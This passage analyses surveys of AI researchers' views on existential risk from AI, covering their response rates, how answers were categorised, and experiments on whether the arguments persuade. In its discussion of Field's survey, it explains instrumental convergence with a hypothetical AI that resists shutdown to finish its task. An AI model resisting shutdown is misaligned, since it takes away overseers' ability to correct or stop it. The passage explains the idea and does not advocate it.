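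Other critics object to the numbers themselves. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models, wrote that he thought there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) complains that such a percentage makes a guess sound scientific. The objection also applies to a survey of 2,778 researchers, because their answers are still guesses. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that people who know a subject well often predict it badly.

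Grace gives two reasons for collecting the guesses anyway. First, people used to say that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax, and the survey showed that this was false. She also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because both regulating a technology and leaving it alone depend on a view of what it will do.

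Her first reason is stronger. More than 1,000 published AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and that is true whatever everyone else thinks and whether or not the researchers are right. Her second reason shows that somebody has to guess, but not that AI researchers guess best. However, a belief's accuracy doesn't matter when the question is how widely researchers hold it.

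People who rarely use probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. This concern is reasonable, because members of the public gave enormously lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds in an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which could not plausibly be meant as a tiny chance, and that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

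These replies make it unlikely that most respondents meant one in a million. They don't rule out the milder concern, raised by a trader on Manifold, that people use 5% as a stock answer for "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it". This could be why the median has stayed at exactly 5% since 2016. A researcher who would have accepted 2% or 8% just as readily hasn't really estimated the probability. AI Impacts could test for this by asking a random group of respondents for odds and giving them examples of rare events, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with the public.

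### How much depends on the people who did not answer

About 85% of the invited researchers did not take part. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably more willing than others to answer, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, removing their answers would only lower the share of respondents giving at least 10% from 38% to about 31%.

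The group also compared people who answered with those who did not. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation should have made the results look slightly less worrying.

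Self-selection can have a huge effect when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University, using a version of the first direct question, before the speakers began. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience also differed in other ways and the question was worded differently, but much of the gap probably arose because worried people are more likely to attend an event about AI risk. AI Impacts seems to have avoided such extreme self-selection because its invitation was vague.

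Applying the bounding formula to the 38% figure requires no assumption about the people who did not respond. With a response rate of 15%, respondents who gave at least a 10% chance make up 0.15 × 0.38, or about 6%, of everyone invited. The 85% who did not respond could all agree with them or all disagree.

| Share of non-respondents who would give at least 10% | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
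| None | 6% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 19% (half the rate among respondents) | 22% |
| 38% (the same rate as respondents) | 38% |
| All | 91% |

The survey alone therefore cannot show whether a small minority or a large majority of AI researchers hold this view, but neither extreme is believable. For the overall share to be as low as 10%, only one non-respondent in 20 could hold the view, compared with more than one respondent in three. A gap that large seems unlikely, because the invitation did not mention risk and offered everyone $50.

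It is easier to imagine that non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This could happen if researchers busy with narrow technical work both ignore surveys and worry less. Even then, more than a fifth of those invited would give it that chance. This was probably a common minority view in 2023.

### How other groups compare

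Other surveys of AI researchers have found somewhat less concern. Grace and colleagues summarise a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts first used and received 524 replies. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence at 2%. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling company, asked 216 American computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end"; 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic. Their answers are weak evidence of how they view existential risk, because an optimist may still fear a small chance of disaster.

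In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish on language technology, the field that produced today's chatbots. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 36% agreed while 64% disagreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the target group, about 5%, took part. If we assume nothing about the views of those who didn't, the share of the whole group that would agree could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

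The 36% is not comparable with AI Impacts' 38%. As noted earlier, respondents could agree without thinking that AI might cause extinction. They could also disagree while worrying about terrorists using AI to design a virus, because the statement covered only decisions made by AI systems. And "plausible" has no fixed meaning, so a researcher who puts the chance at 3% might answer either way.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what their colleagues thought. Researchers who share a worry may keep quiet about it if each wrongly believes that hardly anyone else has it. Surveys about existential risk would be more useful if they regularly included such a question.

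Several groups have given probabilities for outcomes near extinction:

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| General experts on existential risk, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
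| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, within 100 years | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The 2022 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. The groups were small, with only 15 general experts on existential risk. The AI experts' median was about eight times that of the forecasters, who had good records of predicting shorter-term events. AI experts may understand the technology better, or concern about AI may have drawn some of them into the field. The forecasters' records don't show which group is right, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

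The institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside members of the public. Asking the same people repeatedly should show whether their opinions change. This is hard to tell from AI Impacts' surveys because different people answer each time.

The panel forecast the risk of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought AI was about five times as likely to cause such a catastrophe if it progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. In the rapid case, they attributed roughly two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI.

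Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed more about how severe a disaster would be, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before so many people died. A fivefold increase shows what experts think the risk depends on, but it doesn't show how great they think the risk is, because it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 4% to 20%.

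Surveys produce more alarming headlines when they ask about outcomes less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. But examples of a catastrophic outcome included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a wave of cyberattacks that bankrupted several large banks could qualify even if nobody died.

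For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people who work in national security. Of the respondents, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people. That would be deadlier than most wars, but far from extinction.

The highest estimates come from people who work on the problem. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the organisers surveyed attendees, who included leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, was 2033.

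These leaders answered more than two years after the AI authors, so recent progress may explain some of the difference, but selection must explain much of it. People who think the risk is 25% have a much stronger reason to spend their careers on it than people who think it is 1%. Safety leaders who assume other AI researchers have never considered the danger may be mistaking a lower estimate for ignorance.

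## Surveys asking AI researchers what worries them most

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk. The team offers this figure as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers in AI safety research. Whether the figure supports that use depends on how the team sorted the answers and on what a question about people's greatest worry can measure, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

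### How the UCL survey worked

No list of the world's AI researchers exists, so the team made one from an online repository where both academic and company researchers post papers. The team collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language technology posted between January 2020 and February 2024. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random sample of 99,516.

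This group was wider than the one AI Impacts invited, which was limited to authors from a few leading conferences and a journal. The wider group included scientists who use AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

The questionnaire was open for a month, and the team sent two reminders but offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. About 5.3% of the people invited finished, and the team analysed answers from 4.3%, leaving out a fifth of the finished questionnaires. The only reason the paper gives for excluding a finished questionnaire is an unticked consent box, and a fifth seems a surprisingly high share of people to have missed it.

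Only 3,718 people, or 3.7% of those invited, wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry. The share of all invited researchers who would put existential risk first therefore depends almost entirely on those who didn't answer. For that share to be 10%, about 10% of those who didn't answer would have to put existential risk first, three times the rate among those who did. This is possible, but it's hard to see why people with such a grave worry about AI would be less willing than others to answer a survey about it.

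The team tried grouping the answers with software, but this did not help, so it sorted them by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and came up with 65 categories. The team discussed and refined these, then sorted all the answers into 51 categories, including one for answers that fitted nowhere else. Each answer could go into up to three categories. For example, an answer saying that companies would use AI to sack their staff and keep the profits could count under jobs, inequality and the profit motive.

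Hand sorting is a sensible way to handle short and often ambiguous answers, but it depends on judgement. The paper does not report how often two people sorting the same answers would have agreed. This matters more for existential risk than for a category like privacy, because existential risk overlaps with several other categories.

### What the researchers wrote

The most common answers and those closest to existential risk were as follows:

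| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth, with about 126 answers, behind hype (5.1%), bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%) but ahead of environmental damage (1.3%). Only 1.4% of respondents said that nothing about AI worried them.

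The 3.4% leaves out some answers that AI safety researchers would probably count. The team's example of an answer about disempowerment was "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable and general. If the disempowerment were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe under the definition used here. An example from the safety category was that AGI is approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety".

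Adding alignment and control to existential risk gives 7.4%, and including advanced AI, safety and disempowerment gives 12.0%. But these sums can count the same person more than once, because an answer such as "a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone" could fall into three of the five categories. The true total for all five could be anywhere from 4.0%, the size of the largest category, if the overlap is as great as possible, to 12.0% if there is none.

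The team reports that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The four categories' separate shares add up to 26.8%, so double counting inflated the sum by only about 7%. If the five categories related to existential risk overlapped to a similar degree, they would cover about 11% of answers.

A total of 11% would slightly exceed the largest single category, which makes existential risk look much less marginal than sixteenth place does. But 11% is too generous, because someone worried about alignment may be thinking of a hiring tool that ignores what its users want, and one answer under advanced AI was simply "I think the most interesting one is AGI." Other themes also grow when their categories are combined, and the harmful or careless use of AI would still be more than twice as common. A fair summary is that between 3% and 11% of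 respondents put existential risk or something close to it first.

Some answers in other categories may also have been about existential risk. A fear that terrorists will use AI to design a disease that kills everyone would probably be counted under malicious use. But the respondent the team chose as an example of that category was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and mentioned HAL and Skynet, the murderous computers from science fiction films. The respondent worried about how people use much less capable systems. This person had clearly heard of the danger of rogue AI and dismissed it, so a lack of awareness does not explain the low priority they gave it.

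Respondents' main worries varied greatly with their views about AGI. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. (These figures look too low to cover both categories together, so they probably refer to just one.) By contrast, hype was the main worry of 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable and 2% of those who did.

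Expecting AGI evidently does not make most researchers afraid of it. Among those who thought it inevitable, very few named existential risk as their top worry, and this group was much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who doubt AGI will arrive understandably worry more about exaggerated claims than about losing control of it.

### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

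O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, a phrase they take from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On this view, AI may be very powerful, but its dangers come mainly from how people use it, as with cars or medicines.

Besides the 3% figure, the survey's format and timing support this conclusion. Respondents could write anything in an empty box, whereas people taking AI Impacts' survey read the word "extinction" and had to estimate its probability. Newspapers and politicians had been discussing existential risk for more than a year, so most respondents had probably come across the idea. They still wrote about criminals, fake news and jobs.

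Their other answers were consistent with this. Their top three concerns from a list of possible harms were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three that members of the British public had chosen in an earlier official survey. 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while only 9% thought the risks were greater. If engineers who had worked on a new bridge were asked what worried them most about it, and nearly all mentioned traffic, tolls or noise while only 3% mentioned collapse, most people would happily drive across it.

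The team also draws on earlier work in the sociology of technology, which suggests that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. If this is true of AI, the most confident predictions, whether of disaster or of paradise, will tend to come from executives and campaigners, and a survey of ordinary researchers should find a wider and less dramatic range of worries, as the UCL survey did.

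The bridge comparison is imperfect because engineers who don't mention collapse have usually calculated that the bridge will stand, and nobody can do an equivalent calculation for an AI system more capable than its makers. Researchers may leave out existential risk because they have good reasons to dismiss it or because they rarely think about it.

Professional caution is another possible reason. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes how the field became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when it had a bad reputation for overpromising. Academics were a large majority of UCL's respondents, and some may have chosen a worry they could support with evidence, even if a more speculative one also troubled them.

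The answers about AGI are even harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is a normal technology. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and a machine that could match people at nearly every intellectual task would not be much like a car. The team did not define AGI, so some respondents may have had something more modest in mind. The survey better supports the narrower conclusion that most researchers worry most about how people use AI, whatever they expect the technology to become.

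### How the 3% and 5% figures can both be right

In the title of an article about the UCL survey, Karanam asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, and answers, "Our survey suggests not". That answer goes further than the evidence, because the team asked for only one worry and anyone with two had to leave one out.

Imagine that 100 researchers answer both surveys, first estimating the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similar, and then naming their greatest worry:

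| Estimated chance of extinction or similar | Researchers | Of these, name existential risk as greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 1% | 25 | 0 |
| 5% | 15 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 3 |

The median estimate is 5%, because 45 researchers give a lower number and 40 give a higher one. Only three name existential risk as their greatest worry. The other 37 who give it at least a 10% chance worry more about something else, perhaps because they think that harm is certain or already happening. One newspaper could correctly report that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction, and another that 97% of them worry more about other things, because how likely researchers think extinction is and what worries them most are different questions.

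These numbers are invented, but the people Grace and colleagues surveyed also worried more about false information than existential risk, even though their median estimate of that risk was 5%. This is good evidence that the two teams did not simply survey different kinds of people.

Even so, the combination is strange if people worry about harms in proportion to their size and likelihood. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, and few people expect misinformation or fraud to do nearly as much damage. Some of the 5% may represent futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which would also be a far greater loss than the harms most respondents named.

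There are two likely explanations. Researchers may mean the 5% seriously but worry most about harms they can see now or do something about, just as a smoker may worry more about next month's rent than about lung cancer. In that case, many researchers believe in a serious risk and give it little priority. Or 5% may be only the stock answer discussed earlier, in which case their belief is weaker than the median suggests.

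The wording of both questions probably contributes as well. Scientific American reports that Thomas Dietterich objected to AI Impacts' survey because asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. An open question may understate concern about extinction, since people tend to write down whatever comes to mind first, and most of them see misinformation more often than they think about extinction.

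AI Impacts and the UCL team could ask the same people how likely they think an existential catastrophe is and what worries them most. They could then ask those who gave a high probability but named a different worry why they did so. The answers would show whether these people doubted their own estimates or saw nothing they could do about the risk.

### Other surveys of risks and benefits

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other surveys of AI researchers, which covered risk in more general terms. None measured concern about existential risk on its own.

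Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, about 8% of those they contacted, and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists had a positive view of AI, compared with 4.4% of the public.

Given this result, the UCL team's 87% could include many people who see very high risks and equally high benefits, as well as people who see little risk of any kind.

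In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI. According to TechSpot, 82% thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it. Both majority answers show wariness about how AGI might be built and who would control it, but respondents could have chosen them out of fear of monopolies, unsafe products or extinction.

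In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. If they thought AGI was far off, they had less reason to put existential risk first. However, they answered before the AI systems of 2026, which can do much more than the systems they knew.

The Pew Research Center compared the views of the American public with those of 1,013 people it called AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. Researchers who are optimistic about AI may therefore still think its risks need to be managed. But support for regulation is weak evidence of concern about existential risk, since a person might want rules only to protect privacy or prevent discrimination.

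A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found a different order of worries. Experts who responded in late 2025 put weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, concentration of power and false information among the most important risks. Malicious use and misinformation were also near the top of the UCL results, but dangerous capabilities are much closer to what AI safety researchers worry about.

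Recent progress could explain why dangerous capabilities ranked so high, but so could the method. These experts judged a ready-made list, so they all had to consider dangerous capabilities, whereas the UCL respondents had to come up with their own worry. The experts were also a panel of specialists in AI risk and related subjects, not a random sample of people who write AI papers.

### Do more researchers now want to slow AI down?

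In the newest result, from November 2026, Sandle reported that a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development (work on the most capable models). He takes this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

It was not confined to them in 2024 either. In the UCL survey, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and only 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). The three surveys that have asked about pace used very different questions:

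| Survey | What researchers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | The pace over five years that would make them most optimistic | 35% slower, 27% current pace, 39% faster |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | Whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible | About 40% disagreed, 29% agreed |
| Sandle, reported in November 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

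A researcher could have given the more cautious answer in one of these surveys and not in another without changing her mind. Suppose she was happy with the pace of AI in 2023 but thought companies should not race each other. She would have chosen the current pace in the first survey and disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible in the second. The third question, unlike the other two, covers only frontier AI.

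The majority could also come from who was surveyed. Suppose that 35% of AI researchers in general want to slow down, as in 2023, and that 80% of AI safety researchers do. If safety researchers made up 40% of a sample, 53% of the sample would want to slow down, even if nobody's opinion had changed since 2023. The headline figure cannot show whether this happened, because that depends on whom the organisers invited and how many of them answered. The result may therefore reflect a change in opinion since 2024 or a different group of respondents.

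A real change would not be surprising. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* reports that it is now very hard to find a specific task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon. In 2024 a researcher could more easily dismiss the dangers of very capable AI as speculation. But the paper also describes some researchers who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon and "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Researchers' expectations can change without changing what they want companies to do or what they do themselves.

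The best way to test whether researchers' priorities have changed would be to repeat the 2024 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues have published their questions, so they or another team could survey a new random sample of authors from the same repository. If far more than 40% now rejected developing AI as quickly as possible, and far more than 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, that would be good evidence of a change.

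## Whether knowing the arguments makes researchers more concerned

The awareness argument depends on whether researchers who seem unconcerned have never looked at the case for existential risk, or know it and reject it. Severin Field investigated this by asking AI experts how well they knew the main concepts of AI safety and checking whether those who knew more were also more concerned.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

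Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 (10%) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, and 9.3% were safety researchers. These percentages fit a total of 86 people better than 111. If the total was 86, only eight were safety researchers.

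Participants rated how familiar they were with four AI safety concepts and four ordinary machine learning concepts, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (ways to check and control AI systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
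| Coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. For example, a system designed to invent better batteries could not finish the job if someone turned it off, so it might resist shutdown even though nobody had programmed it to value its own survival.

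In the survey, 21% of experts said they knew this idea well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% includes both people who had heard of it and people who had not. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and probably more, so the quotable claim that only 21% had heard of it misstates the result.

Even the correct figures measure whether experts know the terms better than whether they understand the ideas. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Most people who train AI models do something like this, yet 43% of the experts barely knew the term. Similarly, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many of them must have met the idea under another name or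 worked it out themselves.

The survey also asked respondents whether they agreed with nine statements, which Field based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's summary gives 78%). But 10% of the people invited responded, so the share of all invitees who would agree could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. The consent form mentioned AI safety, so people who dislike the subject could opt out. The statement also covers catastrophes that humanity would survive, and a researcher could agree with it just because concern seems responsible.

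### Two clusters of opinion

Field concludes that AI experts fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and believes that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and so thinks researchers should be concerned. People who saw AI as a tool tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety.

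The evidence for two camps is weaker than this description suggests, because the analysis grouped statements, not people. It linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When correlations are that low, many respondents can hold a mixture of views. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, even though they belong to opposite clusters.

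The link between familiarity and concern is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Some comparisons look stronger, though they can rest on few people. For example, at most 26 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well. Of these, 15%, or about four people, thought we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

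### Why familiarity and concern might go together

A survey that questions researchers only once cannot establish whether learning about AI safety made them more concerned. A researcher who can explain instrumental convergence and is worried about existential risk may have become alarmed after reading about the idea on a course. Alternatively, the researcher may have been alarmed by a news story and then read about AI safety to find out more, or may have picked up both the terms and the worry from colleagues who talk about AI safety over lunch. A course for other researchers would make them more concerned only if learning about the subject is what worried this one.

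Colleagues and career choice could explain much of the link in this survey. Safety researchers know these terms from their work, and they disagreed much more strongly than others that catastrophic risks are overstated. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, then by a rough calculation those seven or eight people alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Field gives average opinions for each profession separately, but the −0.23 correlation is for all respondents together.

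An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers could recruit several hundred AI engineers who know little about AI safety and randomly assign half to a course on the arguments for and against existential risk, and half to an equally long course on another subject, such as data privacy. Both groups would estimate the risk before their course, just after it and six months later. Random assignment would make the groups similar in their earlier worries and social circles, so any large difference afterwards should come from the existential risk course.

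The organisers could also teach everyone in some laboratories and only one person in others. If people became more concerned only when their colleagues took the course too, learning alongside colleagues would matter more than the information itself. The organisers could later offer everyone further reading and see whether people who were already worried read more of it.

### Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject

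In the 2023 survey, AI researchers who had given little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This group had answered either "very little", which AI Impacts illustrated with "I can't remember thinking about this", or "a little" ("It has come up in conversation a few times"). Their answers seem to contradict the idea that ignorance explains low concern, because if researchers had to know the arguments before they could take the risk seriously, they should have given a much lower figure.

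However, respondents who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. More thought was therefore associated with somewhat more concern, and this modest difference fits the weak correlation in Field's survey. The same three explanations could apply, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

The two surveys also measured different things. A researcher who has thought for years about robots replacing workers could say she had given the social impacts of such machines "a lot" of thought without having heard of instrumental convergence. The questions about concern differed too. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still agree that catastrophic risks are overstated if she has heard others say 50%.

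The AI Impacts result is good evidence that researchers who have hardly considered the subject do not usually dismiss it. It is weaker evidence that learning about the subject would not change how concerned they are, because people may not be strongly attached to a number they came up with on the spot.

### What happens when people meet the arguments

Field's survey included a small randomised experiment, which gives better evidence of the effect of information than the correlations do. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings: Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, an essay on technological dangers by the programmer Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI that did not mention AGI or existential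 risk.

Participants rated the nine statements again after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Participants rated Russell's text the most plausible, but it did not change opinions significantly more than the others.

This is evidence against a large, immediate effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. The reading took less than five minutes, and people who have just rated a statement may not want to contradict themselves. Some also had specific objections. One reader complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and said the same reasoning would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Persuading this reader would take a better argument rather than an introduction to the subject.

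Longer conversations may have more effect. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, discussed the arguments with 97 AI researchers in interviews. Five or six months later, about half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That effect was not necessarily greater concern, and Gates acknowledges that a very low response rate biased the sample towards friendly people.

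*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured whether people became more or less concerned after hearing the arguments. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event.

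Before the event, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% did, a net change of about two people. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, or by about 11 people. Because so many already agreed, the event had little room to raise overall agreement. Few audiences are this receptive. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

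The audience's estimates of the risk itself had more room to change. The average chance they gave of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but most people chose the same range of probabilities before and after. Those who had known least about the arguments moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
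| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern fits the idea that information raises concern, since newcomers had the most to learn. But before the event, newcomers and people already familiar with the arguments had given similar estimates. If knowledge alone caused concern, the familiar group should already have been more worried. One reason they weren't may be that newcomers who thought the idea silly didn't attend.

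The study also had no comparison group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and felt a higher number was expected, even though the poll was anonymous. Soares and Kestin wrote the study. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, so the result is weak evidence of how AI engineers at a laboratory would react.

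### Months of argument between experts and forecasters

If five minutes of reading and an hour of discussion are too short, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament should have been a better test of whether the arguments persuade people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and offered participants money for persuading others. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (forecasters with strong records on shorter-term events) took part.

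In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, one of the organisers describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Next, the organisers combined the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage and had to explain them in writing.

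*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the organisers asked a few forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that most kept their original views.

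It's hard to blame this on one side's ignorance of AI, because the two groups made similar predictions about how well AI systems would do on standard tests by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 forecasts on various subjects that had come due by mid-2025 and found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall.

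Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought. Forecasts for 2100 leave more room for this than forecasts for next year's election, because forecasters won't be embarrassed by errors that take decades to discover. One piece of evidence for this explanation is that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

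The format may also have been at fault. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that participants had to spread their efforts over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among those he met. Other participants found written comment threads a poor way to settle complicated disagreements. McCluskey did make progress with one sceptic after learning that the sceptic could not see how an AI system would ever understand cause and effect. He recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the sceptic began to think the problem might be solvable.

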